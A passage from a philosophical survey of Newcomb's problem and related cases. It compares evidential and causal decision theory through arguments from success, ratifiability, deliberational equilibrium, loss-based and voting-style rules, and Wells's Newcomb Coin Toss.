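| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

Everyone should say "Up" on heads. On tails, an evidential decision theorist expects 44 from "Down", because the demon will have foreseen it and will guess correctly. They expect only 34 from "Up", because a demon who expects "Up" on both results learns nothing from hearing it and guesses at random. The evidential decision theorist therefore says "Down" on tails, which reveals how the coin landed, and averages 42 over the whole game. Gallow's version of CDT recommends "Up" on tails as well, so the demon always has to guess at random and the player averages 127.

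Weatherson also points out that this result is fragile. If the payoff of 400 were below 60, the evidential decision theorist would do better. Yet that payoff doesn't affect either theory's advice on tails, the only point at which their advice differs.

An evidential decision theorist can reply that all of the other player's lead comes from rounds in which the coin lands heads, when both players say "Up" but the EDT player collects 40 and the other averages 220. When it lands tails, the EDT player says "Down" and earns 44, while the other says "Up" and earns 34. EDT therefore does better if we compare the players only when they choose differently. But this defense of the comparison is again open to Schwarz's objection.

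### Could the two-boxer have won a million?

Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, uses a kind of example from the debate about free will to question whether two-boxers lacked the opportunity to win a million. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt attacked the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided doing. He imagined that Black wants Jones to do something and will force him if Jones is going to decide against it. Jones does it for his own reasons, so Black never acts. Frankfurt judged that Jones is responsible, even though he could not have done otherwise. Ahmed needs only the part of this judgment that says Black's readiness to act deprives Jones of an opportunity.

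Ahmed reaches Newcomb's problem through a series of four cases. In the first, Jones votes in the 2008 US presidential election by pressing a button for McCain or one for Obama. A few seconds before Jones decides to press the McCain button, a particular pattern always occurs in his brain. If a hidden chip detects this pattern, another person, Black, makes Jones choose Obama. In this case the pattern doesn't occur, and Jones votes for Obama unprompted. If the usual judgment about Frankfurt cases is right, Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

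In the second case the chip only keeps a record and Black can't interfere, so Jones does have the opportunity. In the third, Black responds to the pattern by reprogramming the voting machine so that both buttons record a vote for Obama. Jones can press the McCain button, but he can't record a vote for McCain.

Finally, Ahmed replaces the votes with money. The Obama button pays $1,000 and the McCain button pays nothing, but if the chip detects the pattern, Black adds $1,000,000 to the payout, whichever button Jones presses. Jones knows all this, presses the Obama button and gets $1,000. This is a Newcomb problem in which pressing the McCain button corresponds to one-boxing. Whether the chip detects the pattern is settled before Jones chooses, and the Obama button pays $1,000 more either way. EDT still favours the McCain button, as long as Jones thinks the pattern precedes fewer than 99.9%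 of choices of the Obama button.

By the reasoning of the third case, Jones could have pressed the McCain button, but not without getting a million. Ahmed concludes that Jones had an opportunity to get a million. The argument does not require the chip to be infallible. If Black locks Jones in a room with a combination lock that has 100 million settings, Jones might guess the combination, but for practical purposes he has no opportunity to leave.

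A causal decision theorist will answer that the pattern never occurred, so if Jones had pressed the McCain button he would have got nothing. Ahmed accepts that in this sense Jones had no opportunity to win a million. But in the same sense, Jones could have voted for McCain in the first case, because the chip had detected nothing there either and Black would not have interfered if Jones had pressed the McCain button. Ahmed claims only that one cannot keep both the opportunity defence and the usual judgment about Frankfurt cases.

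Causal decision theorists can probably give up the judgment about Frankfurt cases, because their theory is about what you would get by choosing differently, and their defence uses "opportunity" in that sense. Ahmed doubts that lacking an opportunity in this sense is always an excuse, and cites a case of William MacAskill's. The open box contains a stick of gum. If the predictor expected you to leave the gum, the closed box contains a wish that would save a million terminally ill children. It seems reasonable to blame someone who takes both boxes. However, the gum is worth so little that anyone with the slightest suspicion that the choice affects the wish should leave the gum, so we may not learn much about causal decision theory from our reaction.

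### Four averages

Gallow's notation makes it possible to say exactly what the two sides disagree about. For any options A and B,

CER(A | B) = Σ P(K | B) × u(AK)

This is the average return of taking A across the circumstances you would expect to face if you took B. In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer expects to find the million in 10% of rounds and a one-boxer in 90%. There are four averages:

| | In the rounds a two-boxer expects | In the rounds a one-boxer expects |
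|---|---|---|
| One-box | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Two-box | 101,000 | 901,000 |

Erica calls a choice irrational if the alternative does better in the rounds where that alternative is chosen. She concludes that two-boxing is irrational because CER(O | O) is $900,000 and CER(T | T) is $101,000. Chloe calls a choice irrational if the alternative would do better in the same rounds. By her test, two-boxing is not irrational, because CER(O | T) is $100,000 and CER(T | T) is $101,000. One-boxing is irrational by her test because CER(T | O) is $1,000 more than CER(O | O).

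Erica holds fixed the players' options, evidence and desires, and the predictor's 90% reliability, but lets the proportion of full boxes vary from 90% for the one-boxer to 10% for the two-boxer. Chloe holds the contents of the two-boxer's boxes fixed when evaluating either option, which forces the predictor's reliability to vary. Someone who took one box in all of the two-boxer's rounds would find the million in only 10% of them, so the predictor would be wrong about this person 90% of the time. Chloe can object that Erica compares players with different amounts of money in front of them, and Erica can object, as she does about another game in the dialogue, that Chloe compares a predictable player with an unpredictable one.

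Erica and Chloe accept the same four numbers, so neither can refute the other by arithmetic. Erica agrees that two-boxing would have paid $1,000 more in her own rounds, and Chloe agrees that she will end up poorer than Erica. They disagree about which two of the numbers to compare when judging how well someone has chosen.

Erica tries to justify her pair of numbers by saying that she gave up the thousands to get rounds that usually contain a million. Chloe replies that the choice in one round doesn't influence the prediction for the next, so the predictor could have made all its predictions before the first round, and Erica would have had her million-dollar rounds whatever she did. Erica grants that she didn't cause them, but says that leaving the thousands behind is evidence that the millions are there, and that this is enough for her to take the credit. Chloe eventually settles on a rule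 that compares how much each choice loses relative to its alternative, which also favours two-boxing, but neither persuades the other.

### A standoff

Lewis had already called the dispute a standoff. He asked whether one-boxers could at least agree that a predictor can make irrational people rich, whatever rationality turns out to be, and regretfully concluded that they need not. Suppose a predictor announces that it will leave a million for anyone it expects to make the choice that EDT condemns. If EDT condemns one-boxing, the announcement makes one-boxing a sign of a million, and EDT then recommends it. The same goes for two-boxing. If EDT condemns neither, the predictor never leaves a million, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 and EDT condemns one-boxing after all. Every case leads to a contradiction, so a predictor can enrich people whom EDT counts as irrational only by surprising them.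 The two-boxers in Newcomb's problem were not surprised, because they knew what to expect.

Adam Bales reaches a similar conclusion from a general condition on fair comparisons. People's results reflect how rational their decisions were only if their circumstances are the same, apart from the decisions and whatever those decisions make a difference to. Both sides can accept this condition. But if "make a difference" means "cause", the contents of the box have to match, and comparing one-boxers with two-boxers is unfair. If it means "provide evidence about", the contents may differ and the comparison is fair. The argument therefore succeeds only if we have already rejected CDT, and Bales calls the result deadlock.

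This seems right about "Why ain'cha rich?", but other arguments from success may still work. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a single choice in which following CDT loses money in expectation. Wells constructs a game in which, he argues, every player has the same opportunities and followers of EDT end up poorer. Ahmed disputes this in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* and offers a game with the opposite result.

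Greene treats the disagreement as one about how to design an experiment. We could vary what people do and control for everything their acts don't cause, including the prediction. Two-boxing would then earn $1,000 more. Leaving the prediction uncontrolled would favour one-boxing, but we would be measuring only a correlation. Greene prefers to vary the decision theory that people follow. Following a theory that recommends one-boxing causes people to be richer, because the predictor responds to it, even when both boxes are open. Schwarz accepts that if you could decide before the prediction whether to be a one-boxer, you should become one. But he denies that this bears on Newcomb's problem, in which you choose only after the prediction.

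In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that philosophers often claim one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He proposes to measure it by the results of an intervention that makes a whole population follow one theory, for instance through education. A definition like this is welcome, but in Newcomb's problem the results would depend on when the intervention took place. People would win more if they were taught to one-box before the predictor examined them, but if they were taught after the predictor had filled the boxes, they would win more by learning to two-box.

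Intuition doesn't obviously help either. *Newcomb University* (Elga 2020), a short play, introduces a professor who follows CDT and keeps putting his finger into special electrical outlets. Each outlet has scanned his brain. If it predicted that he would touch it, it gives him a shock if he does and a worse one if he doesn't. If it predicted that he wouldn't, it plays a pleasant melody if he does and does nothing if he doesn't. Touching is better in both cases, yet he always gets a shock and people who walk past never do. A second professor, who follows EDT, insists on giving a visitor a painful shock, because a device gave the visitor twenty shocks last week if it predicted that the professor would refrain today.

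Both professors seem mad, but Elga argues that their situations are the same in every way that matters, so anyone who condemns one should approve of the other. He suspects that inessential details mislead us in at least one of the cases. For example, readers may not fully believe that the outlets differ from ordinary ones. Each side therefore has to argue for its own verdict and explain why the opposite one is tempting.

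Neal blames the long stalemate on how abstractly people discuss the problem. He argues that a predictor with present-day technology could use statistical patterns to predict well enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. He hopes that once people see how such a predictor works, they will agree that taking both boxes is rational. But an evidential decision theorist might understand the mechanism and still point to the same difference in average winnings.

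Neal argues that nearly perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate the player's thoughts, and that on a functionalist view of consciousness the simulation would be conscious too. A player could not then tell whether they were the real player or the simulation, whose choice determines what goes in the box. Suppose they think the two are equally likely and care about the real player's winnings. One-boxing then has a 50% chance of causing a gain of $1,000,000 and a 50% chance of costing $1,000, so CDT also recommends it.

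## Doors and envelopes: when the better option depends on the choice

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains, so a causal decision theorist can recommend it without knowing what the predictor expected. Other games have no option like this, and which choice looks better depends on which one you think you will make. Two such games cause trouble for Chloe, the two-boxer in Gallow's dialogue, when she tries to say whose winnings we may fairly compare.

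In the door game, you open a black door or a white door and keep whatever is behind it. A predictor has put $100 behind the door it expected you to leave closed, and its predictions are correct for 80% of the people who choose each door. If you take black, there is a 20% chance that the money is there, so black is worth $20 on average. White would have been worth $80 in the same rounds. If you take white, white is worth $20 on average and black would have been worth $80.

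In the envelope game, envelope Y holds a sure $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor expected you to take Y, and nothing if it expected you to take X. This time the predictor is right about 90% of the people who choose each envelope. The average values are:

| | In the rounds of people who take this option | In the rounds of people who take the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Black door | 20 | 80 |
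| White door | 20 | 80 |
| Envelope X | 10 | 90 |
| Envelope Y | 20 | 20 |

CDT weights each possible prediction by your current credence in it, which depends on how likely you think you are to choose each option. If b is your credence that you will take black, CDT values black at 80 − 60b and white at 20 + 60b. Black looks better while b is below one half. But as you make up your mind to take black, b rises past one half and white looks better. Armendt (2019) observes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that the only new information in such a case may come from the deliberation itself.

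EDT avoids this problem because it values each option using only the rounds of people who take it. It therefore values the doors equally, at $20 each, and ranks Y ($20) above X ($10).

### Death in Damascus and the psychopath button

Both games descend from Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus. In Podgorski's version (*Tournament Decision Theory*, 2022), you learn that Death has an appointment with you tomorrow and has already predicted whether you will be in Aleppo or Damascus. He will go to the city he predicted. You would survive in the other, but Death is extremely good at predicting where people go.

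In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow makes the cities unequal. Death correctly predicts the choices of 90% of the people who go to Damascus but only 60% of those who go to Aleppo. If survival is worth 10 and death 0, Aleppo is worth 4 to people who go there, and Damascus would have been worth 6 to them. Damascus is worth 1 to people who go there, and Aleppo would have been worth 9. CDT recommends Aleppo if you are less than 80% confident that you will go there, and Damascus if you are more confident than that. Gallow finds it most disturbing that you can predict this reversal. You already knew that deciding on Aleppo would be evidence that Death was there, so a theory of rational choice should have taken that into account from the start.

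Andy Egan's psychopath button (2007) is closer to the envelope game. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would prefer a world without them, but he would much rather live with them than die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Paul initially thinks he is probably not a psychopath, so CDT recommends pressing. Egan thinks pressing is irrational, and EDT agrees. *Egan and Agents* reports that informal polls of philosophers with no training in decision theory strongly support Egan.

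Suppose that refraining is worth 0, surviving in a world without psychopaths is worth 10, and dying is worth −100. Suppose also that 90% of the people who press are psychopaths, but only 5% of those who refrain are. Then pressing has an expected value of −89 for people who press, and would have had an expected value of 4.5 for people who refrain. Refraining is the safe option, like Y, and pressing is a gamble that has the higher expected value only for people who refrain.

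Lewis accused EDT of following an ostrich's policy of managing the news. *Egan and Agents* argues that Paul would be the ostrich if he ignored the evidence that pressing would give him about its effects. The paper keeps EDT but changes its formula in cases where agents can tell in advance that it would mislead them. The changed formula gives the relevant fact the same probability under every option. The agent in the smoking lesion problem may then smoke, while Paul still refrains from pressing.

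### Comparing options within one player's rounds

Chloe's test for Newcomb's problem is whether the alternative would have done better in the same rounds. Every option in the two new games fails this test. People who take either door would have made $60 more on average by taking the other. People who take X would have made $10 more with Y, and people who take Y would have made $70 more with X. Chloe could say, as Harper did, that these games have no rational choice, but she would prefer to avoid that conclusion.

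The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a related requirement called ratifiability. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, informally describes a ratifiable act as one that is "optimal if chosen". Neither the doors nor the envelopes are ratifiable. Under a more lenient rule, an agent would choose among the ratifiable options if there are any, and use some other test if there are none.

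An example from Skyrms also counts against the lenient rule. There are three shells, J, K and L. If the predictor expected you to take J, there is $1 under J and nothing under the others. If it expected K, there is $9 under K, $10 under L and nothing under J. If it expected L, there is $10 under K, $9 under L and nothing under J. With an accurate predictor, only J is ratifiable, because people who take K or L would have made a dollar more by taking the other. Yet people who take J get $1, while people who take K or L get $9. Spencer and Wells conclude in *Why Take Both Boxes?* that being ratifiable does not make an option more worth choosing.

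### Deliberating until neither option looks better

When Chloe thought about the doors, she went back and forth until she was equally likely to take either, and then both looked equally good. Skyrms, Arntzenius and Joyce have developed versions of CDT in which this kind of equilibrium is central. You raise your credence that you will take whichever option looks better, evaluate the options again, and continue until you have no reason to change your credences.

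In the envelope game, let x be your credence that you will take X. The probability that X holds $100 is 0.1x + 0.9(1 − x), so the expected value of X is 90 − 80x dollars. This equals the sure $20 in Y when x is 7/8.

Chloe hopes to get a common standard by comparing all strategies in the rounds that a player at equilibrium would face. That player takes X seven times in eight and finds $100 in X in 20% of rounds. Across all the rounds this player faces, X and Y both average $20, so no strategy seems to do better than any other.

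However, the player at equilibrium averages $11.25, not $20. They average $10 when they take X and $20 when they take Y, and 7/8 × $10 + 1/8 × $20 = $11.25. X holds $100 in a fifth of all rounds, but in only a tenth of the rounds in which the player takes it. Chloe gets the $20 figure only by assuming that her choice is unrelated to the prediction. A coin flip might make that true, but the producers banned coins and dice, so whatever settles her choice is in her brain, which the predictor has scanned.

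As in Newcomb's problem, giving different players the same rounds changes how reliable the predictor is. In the door game, let m be the proportion of rounds in which the money is behind the black door, and let b now be the proportion in which the player takes black. If the predictor is 80% reliable, then

m = 0.2b + 0.8(1 − b) = 0.8 − 0.6b

When the money is behind black in half of the rounds, the predictor can be 80% reliable only about a player who takes black half of the time. Someone who took black in every round would find the money half of the time, so the predictor would be wrong about them half of the time. Chloe next considers treating everyone as unpredictable. This is even-handed, but she would be working out how well she would do in a different game from the one she is playing.

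Erica takes Y every time, makes $20 a round, and asks Chloe why she isn't rich. Chloe can't reply that she did as well as anyone could have in her own rounds, because Y holds $20 in every round and she would have made $20 a round by always taking it. Nor can she make the usual complaint about unequal opportunities, because Erica doesn't need to compare different rounds. Erica's objection seems decisive against using the equilibrium to measure long-run success.

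It is less clear that it refutes the equilibrium as an account of how to deliberate. Podgorski's worry about that account is different: the process ends in credences about what you will do, when the question was what to do. An agent may be unable to randomise, so we can't always read "7/8 on X" as an instruction. Joyce can answer with David Velleman's view that a decision just is a certain kind of self-fulfilling belief about what you will do, but this commits the theory to much more than it began with. Some philosophers also deny that an agent can have credences about its own options while deliberating. If they are right, ordinary CDT may make no recommendation in these games either.

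The equilibrium can also conflict with intuition when the options are unequal. In a version of Death in Damascus that Podgorski bases on Egan's cases, your friends and family live in Aleppo. Dying there is worth 100 and surviving there 1,100, while dying in Damascus is worth 0 and surviving there 1,000. With a perfect predictor, the equilibrium is a 55% credence in staying in Aleppo, but most people would say you should simply stay. EDT also recommends staying, because its expected value is 100 for Aleppo and 0 for Damascus.

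In Simon Huttegger's theory, deliberation brings the advice of EDT and CDT into agreement. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) extends this theory to unstable decisions.

### Counting what each choice forgoes

Chloe finally gives up looking for a single set of rounds. She agrees to judge each player in the rounds that player would expect, but she asks how much money the player's choices forgo in those rounds, instead of how much the player has at the end. In the notation for averages from Newcomb's problem, the loss from choosing A when the alternative is B is

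L(A) = CER(B | A) − CER(A | A)

and you should choose the option with the smaller loss. Gallow and David James Barnett both defend this rule for choices between two options. Two-boxing has a loss of −$1,000, which is a gain, while one-boxing has a loss of $1,000. Each door has a loss of $60, so you may take either. Chloe thinks that forgoing money is forgivable when it is unavoidable, and that one-boxers do it needlessly.

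The rule also gives the popular verdicts in Egan's case and similar cases. With the numbers above, pressing the psychopath button has a loss of 89 and refraining has a loss of 4.5, so Paul should refrain. In the unequal version of Death in Damascus, going to Aleppo has a loss of 2 and going to Damascus has a loss of 8.

The rule is hardest to accept in the envelope game. The loss is $10 for X and $70 for Y, so Chloe must take X. She will average $10 a round, which is less than she made at equilibrium and half of what Erica makes. Erica calls this silly. Chloe answers that an heir may be richer than a good investor without having invested well. In the rounds Erica expects, the better envelope holds $90 on average and she takes $20. In the rounds Chloe expects, the better envelope holds $20 on average and she takes $10. Chloe concludes that Erica makes more money but also misses out on more,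 $70 a round compared with $10 for Chloe.

An evidential decision theorist will reply that those $90 envelopes turn up only for people who leave them alone. An inheritance, by contrast, is usually there even for heirs who are disposed to spend it. Chloe can still insist that the money is there when Erica chooses. But Chloe has now given up the ordinary thought she wanted to keep, that choosing well tends to make people richer.

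It is also doubtful that she has stopped equalising opportunities. With two options, A has a smaller loss than B exactly when

CER(A | A) + CER(A | B) > CER(B | A) + CER(B | B)

We would get the same result by pooling equal numbers of rounds from people who take A and people who take B, and asking which option would do better across the pool. In the envelope game, X averages $50 across the pool and Y averages $20. CDT gives the same verdict if you begin with a credence of one half in each option. So the loss rule compares the two options in the same rounds, but no one who always takes X, or always takes Y, would face that mixture. Chloe can say that the pool is only a way to do the calculation, and that what matters is how much each choice would waste in the rounds she would actually expect.

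Causal decision theorists disagree about the reverse case, in which choosing an option is evidence that it is the better one. In Gallow's example, a fairy godmother has left cake in the city where she expected you to go. She is right about 90% of the people who go to Damascus and 60% of those who go to Aleppo. Plain CDT recommends Aleppo if you begin more than 80% confident that you will go there, and Damascus otherwise.

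Weatherson finds four positions on choices with this structure. Arntzenius and Johan Gustafsson follow EDT. Gallow, Barnett, Podgorski and Ralph Wedgwood compare the totals for the two options, as in the inequality above. Jack Spencer and Melissa Fusco permit either option. Joyce holds that the answer depends on how likely you think you are, at the start of deliberation, to choose each option. The first two rules both favour Damascus, but they can disagree when an option that does well for the people who choose it would do badly for everyone else.

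### Three boxes and a cycle

Barnett extends the loss rule to choices among more than two options in the simplest way, by saying that you should prefer A to B whenever you would prefer A if they were the only two options. Gallow shows that this can make your preferences circular.

You must take one of three boxes, P, Q or R. If the predictor expected you to take P, it put $50 in R. If it expected Q, it put $150 in P, and if it expected R, it put $100 in Q. The other two boxes are empty in each case. The predictor is right 80% of the time, and each of the two possible mistakes has a 10% chance. The averages are:

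| | In the rounds of people who take P | In the rounds of people who take Q | In the rounds of people who take R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box P | 15 | 120 | 15 |
| Box Q | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Box R | 40 | 5 | 5 |

P beats Q by 115, because people who take P do $5 better than they would have done with Q, and people who take Q do $110 worse than they would have done with P. Q beats R by 80, because people who take Q do $5 better than they would have done with R, and people who take R do $75 worse than they would have done with Q. But R beats P by 15, because people who take R do only $10 worse than they would have done with P, while people who take P do $25 worse than they would have done with R. You would therefore prefer P to Q, Q to R, and R to P.

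This pattern is familiar from voting theory. If three voters rank the candidates ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another C to A. Briggs (2010), in *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes*, treats decision rules as voting rules in which the voters are the agent's possible future selves, one for each option. Briggs argues that no decision rule can do everything we want, just as no voting rule can. EDT seems to go wrong in medical versions of Newcomb's problem, and CDT in Egan's cases. Wedgwood designed the theory in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem* to handle both, but Briggs has counterexamples to it too.

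In the three-box game, the cycle depends on which selves vote. Barnett's rule counts only the votes of the self who takes R and the self who takes P when deciding between R and P. The self who takes Q would also prefer P to R, by $120 to $5. If all three selves voted on every pair and the majority won, P would beat both of the others.

Gallow keeps the two-way contests but uses a different voting method, from Nicolaus Tideman. You list the preferences from largest margin to smallest and go down the list, striking out any preference that would complete a cycle with those above it. Here you keep P over Q (115) and Q over R (80), strike out R over P (15), and take P. When margins tie, you consider the reasonable ways of ordering them and may take any option that ranks first under at least one. For instance, if the three prizes were all $100, you could take any box.

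Podgorski also has each option compete with every other, and picks the winner by the overall results. One simple way to score this tournament is to add up each option's margins of victory and subtract its margins of defeat. P then scores 115 − 15 = 100, Q scores −35 and R scores −65, so P wins again.

But adding up margins makes the result depend on how finely we divide the options. Suppose we add two more boxes exactly like R. P now loses three contests by 15 and falls to 70, while Q wins three by 80 and rises to 125. It seems wrong that duplicates of the worst box should decide between the other two. Gallow proves that adding or removing duplicates never changes which of the other options his rule permits. He also notes that duplicates can affect plain CDT if you always start out equally likely to choose each option. With five equally good roads to Aleppo and one to Damascus, you would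 begin more than 80% confident of going to Aleppo, and under CDT you would go there for the cake.

An evidential decision theorist may see no need for the voting method, since EDT gives each box a single number ($15 for P, $10 for Q and $5 for R), and a ranking by single numbers can't form a cycle. The voting method reaches the same ranking here in many more steps, but it still recommends two-boxing, which is an advantage for a causal decision theorist.

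### When the certainly worse option looks right

Adding a third option can also lead people to reject a principle that almost all two-boxers accept, which is that you may never choose a causally dominated option. One option causally dominates another if it is better in every state that you know you can't influence. The principle is the usual argument for taking both boxes, but Spencer and Wells, who are two-boxers, think it is false.

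Spencer and Wells aim one of their examples at CDT itself. You can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. If a predictor called the Frustrater expected you to take one of the boxes, it put $100 in the other, and if it expected you to take the envelope, it put $50 in each box. The boxes always contain $100 in total, so their expected values under CDT add up to $100, and at least one must be worth $50 or more. CDT therefore never recommends the envelope, whatever your credences. Spencer and Wells think you should take it, since a reliable Frustrater will usually have left the box you choose empty. Ahmed had made a similar point with a version of Death in Damascus in which you can pay a small fee to let an unpredictable coin choose your city. EDT recommends paying the fee, but CDT never does.

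Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, replies that CDT rejects the envelope only if we assume the agent is risk-neutral. A risk-averse agent may reasonably prefer a sure $40 to an even chance of $100. Causal decision theorists can then either accept risk aversion or dismiss the envelope's appeal as a symptom of it.

Risk aversion is less help with a related predictor, the Semi-Frustrater. You press a white or a black button with either hand and receive what is in the box of that colour. The Semi-Frustrater has put $100 in the box it expected you not to choose and left the other empty. Because it scanned only half of your brain, its prediction is right 90% of the time if you use your right hand but only 50% if you use your left. Using your right hand earns you an extra $5.

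Whichever box holds the money, pressing white with your right hand pays $5 more than pressing it with your left, and the same is true of black. But people who use their right hands average $15 (0.1 × $100 + $5), while people who use their left average $50. Spencer and Wells say you should use your left hand, which means choosing a dominated option.

They expect the objection that one-boxers also get rich by choosing a dominated option. They answer with the opportunity defence, which is that one-boxers get richer because they usually choose in rooms that hold far more money. With the Semi-Frustrater, every room contains exactly $105, counting the bonus, so right-handers can't attribute their lower winnings to having less money available.

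Matching only the total is a weaker standard for a fair comparison than two-boxers usually demand. Every room contains the same total, but when right-handers press white, the $100 is usually behind black, whereas left-handers who press white find it behind white half of the time. If the contents of each box must also match, right-handers do $5 better in every comparison, just as two-boxers do $1,000 better. Spencer and Wells therefore need a reason for matching the total but not the arrangement.

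Spencer and Wells's main argument, which doesn't depend on the rooms, starts from the claim that a quantity can guide your choice only if you could know that some option maximises it, and could still know this supposing you take that option. In Newcomb's problem, you can know that taking both boxes gets you the most money available, and you would still know it after deciding to take them. With the Semi-Frustrater, no option looks best by CDT's measure once you suppose that you will take it, so that measure can't guide you. This gives Spencer and Wells a new argument for two-boxing that doesn't use the dominance principle. One-boxers can still reject the assumption that you objectively ought to get the most money available. Ahmed's suggestion to Spencer and Wells was to replace it with a measure that holds fixed only the facts that your choice gives no evidence about.

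Gallow's voting method also favours the left hand, but for a different reason. You have a weak reason to prefer white with the right hand to white with the left, and a much stronger reason to prefer black with the left hand to white with the right. The same holds with the colours swapped. These four preferences form a cycle, so the stronger reasons override the weak ones. Gallow compares this with God offering you as many days in heaven as you can name. Every number you could name is worse than some other number, so being worse than another option can't be enough to rule a number out.

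In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow argues that no plausible theory with stable advice satisfies Leonard Savage's sure thing principle. Roughly, if you would prefer one option on learning that something is true, and would also prefer it on learning that it is false, you should prefer it before you find out. Gallow's advice violates this principle in the Semi-Frustrater. If you learned where the $100 was, you would reach for that button with your right hand, wherever it was, but while you don't know, Gallow would have you use your left. Other causal decision theorists may prefer to keep the principle and accept advice that changes as they make up their minds.

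## Two games built to give every player equal chances

Wells accepts the two-boxers' answer to "Why ain'cha rich?", but he still thinks winnings can show who chooses well, provided that a player's luck is independent of how the player will choose. He wants a game that meets this condition and in which EDT and CDT recommend different choices.

He starts with a game that has no predictor. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a check for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. You must take the box, but you can take it free or pay $3,000 for it. Taking it free gains you $1,000 a round on average, and paying for it loses you $2,000. The boxes don't explain why people who keep paying do worse, since theirs contain the check as often as anyone else's. The test is fair, but EDT and CDT both pass it by taking the box free.

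Newcomb's problem does produce a disagreement if players can look inside the closed box first or pay to choose without looking. A follower of EDT who looks will take both boxes whatever she sees, and this is a sign that the closed box will be empty. If the predictor is 90% reliable, she would pay up to $799,000 not to look. This is odd, but she still ends up richer than a follower of CDT, and the predictor still favours some players over others.

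Arntzenius's baseball bets have a different flaw: CDT's advice is unstable. If you hear that your bet will lose and you expect to back the Yankees, you should infer that the Red Sox will win, which makes the Red Sox look like the better bet. If you expect to back the Red Sox, the Yankees look better. Wells shows that a follower of CDT who foresees this would, like a follower of EDT, pay a small fee to silence the predictor, so neither ends up ahead.

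### Newcomb Coin Toss

Wells's own game keeps the coin, the check, the invoice and the $3,000 price. Once the coin has settled what is in the box, a predictor predicts whether you will buy it and sets a light according to these rules:

| | Predictor expects you to buy | Predictor expects you to take the box free |
|---|---|---|
| Check in the box | a second coin decides | on |
| Invoice in the box | off | a second coin decides |

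You may look at the light at no cost, or pay $2,000 to choose without seeing it. Either way, you then buy the box or take it free. The predictor arrives too late to affect the contents, so every player's box contains the check half the time.

Suppose that the predictor is always right. In 400 rounds, a player who looks and then always buys, and a player who looks and then always takes the box free, can expect these results:

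| | Light on | Light off | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 100 checks, 0 invoices: average 3,000 | 100 checks, 200 invoices: average −3,667 | average −2,000 |
| Take it free | 200 checks, 100 invoices: average 2,667 | 0 checks, 100 invoices: average −4,000 | average 1,000 |

Eva, who follows EDT, would buy after seeing either light. If the light is on, buying is a sure sign of the check, so she expects $3,000 from buying and $2,667 from taking the box free. If it is off, taking the box free is a sure sign of the invoice, so she expects −$3,667 from buying and −$4,000 from taking it free. But before she has seen the light, her choice is no evidence about the contents, and she would much rather take the box free. She can foresee that if she looks, she will buy and average −$2,000. If she pays the fee, she will take the box free and average $1,000 − $2,000 = −$1,000, so she pays it.

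Casey, who follows CDT, reasons that buying costs $3,000 whatever is in the box. He takes it free after either light, has no reason to avoid looking, and averages $1,000. Wells concludes that Eva is poorer because she chooses badly, and he gives up EDT because of this argument.

The predictor need not be perfect. At 99% accuracy, EDT still assigns buying an expected value about $200 higher than taking the box free, whichever light Eva sees. But EDT recommends buying only when accuracy is above about 97%, a much higher threshold than the 50.05% above which it recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

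The pattern in the table is an instance of Simpson's paradox. Buyers do better than non-buyers whether the light is on or off, but they do worse overall, because the light is off in three quarters of their rounds and everyone does badly when it is off. In the smoking lesion problem, holding a common cause fixed removes a misleading correlation. Here the light is a common effect of the contents and the prediction, and holding it fixed creates a correlation between buying and the check. An evidential decision theorist can reply that Eva can't ignore the light once she has seen it. But Casey also uses the light to estimate what is in the box, and he does so without treating his own choice as further evidence.

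### Tying one's hands

Eva would do as well as Casey if she could commit at the start to looking and then taking the box for free. EDT ranks that plan highest. Wells agrees, and distinguishes two versions of the game. In one, the players write down both decisions in advance, a proxy carries them out, and EDT and CDT do equally well. In the other, the players must act for themselves, and they have strong evidence that they will do whatever seems rational to them when the time comes. Eva can't count the plan as an option in this version, because she doubts that she would stick to it.

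Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne have defended the principle that a theory's strange consequences don't count against it if they arise only for agents who can't bind themselves. On this view, Eva's losses show only that being able to bind oneself is useful.

Wells replies that Casey can't bind himself either, and an inability that both players share can't explain why one of them does worse. He adds that agents who can bind themselves have more options and so face a different decision problem, and good advice in one problem doesn't make up for bad advice in another. He would accept the weaker principle that a consequence counts against no theory in particular if every theory needs binding to avoid it, but CDT avoids this one without binding.

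The first answer is too quick, because even if neither player can bind themselves, only Eva needs to, since EDT will later recommend something she now hopes she won't do. But the complaint is then about EDT's later advice, which is where Wells thinks the fault lies. He adds that, by EDT's own standard, Eva should become a follower of CDT for the game if she can. A causal decision theorist shouldn't press this very hard. As Schwarz grants, CDT likewise implies that its followers should become one-boxers if they can do so before the prediction in Newcomb's problem.

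### Do Eva and Casey face the same problem?

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed replies that Wells has not presented any decision problem in which followers of EDT have the same opportunities as followers of CDT and end up poorer. He argues that Wells's example can generate four different problems, and that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each, though they typically have better opportunities too. He also claims that in another case followers of CDT have the same opportunities as followers of EDT and end up worse off.

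According to Weatherson, the main objection is that the players start with different evidence about what looking would lead to, so their first decisions cannot be fairly compared. Eva knows that she will follow EDT after seeing the light, while Casey knows that he will follow CDT.

If an EDT agent and a CDT agent have the same expectation about what they will do after looking, the two theories agree about the fee. If both agents are sure that they will buy after looking, then looking is worth −$2,000 and paying the fee is worth −$1,000, so both theories recommend paying. If both are sure that they will take the box free, both theories recommend looking. EDT and CDT also agree about what Eva does next, which is to take the box free. She loses money even though CDT permits each of her choices, given what she expects of herself.

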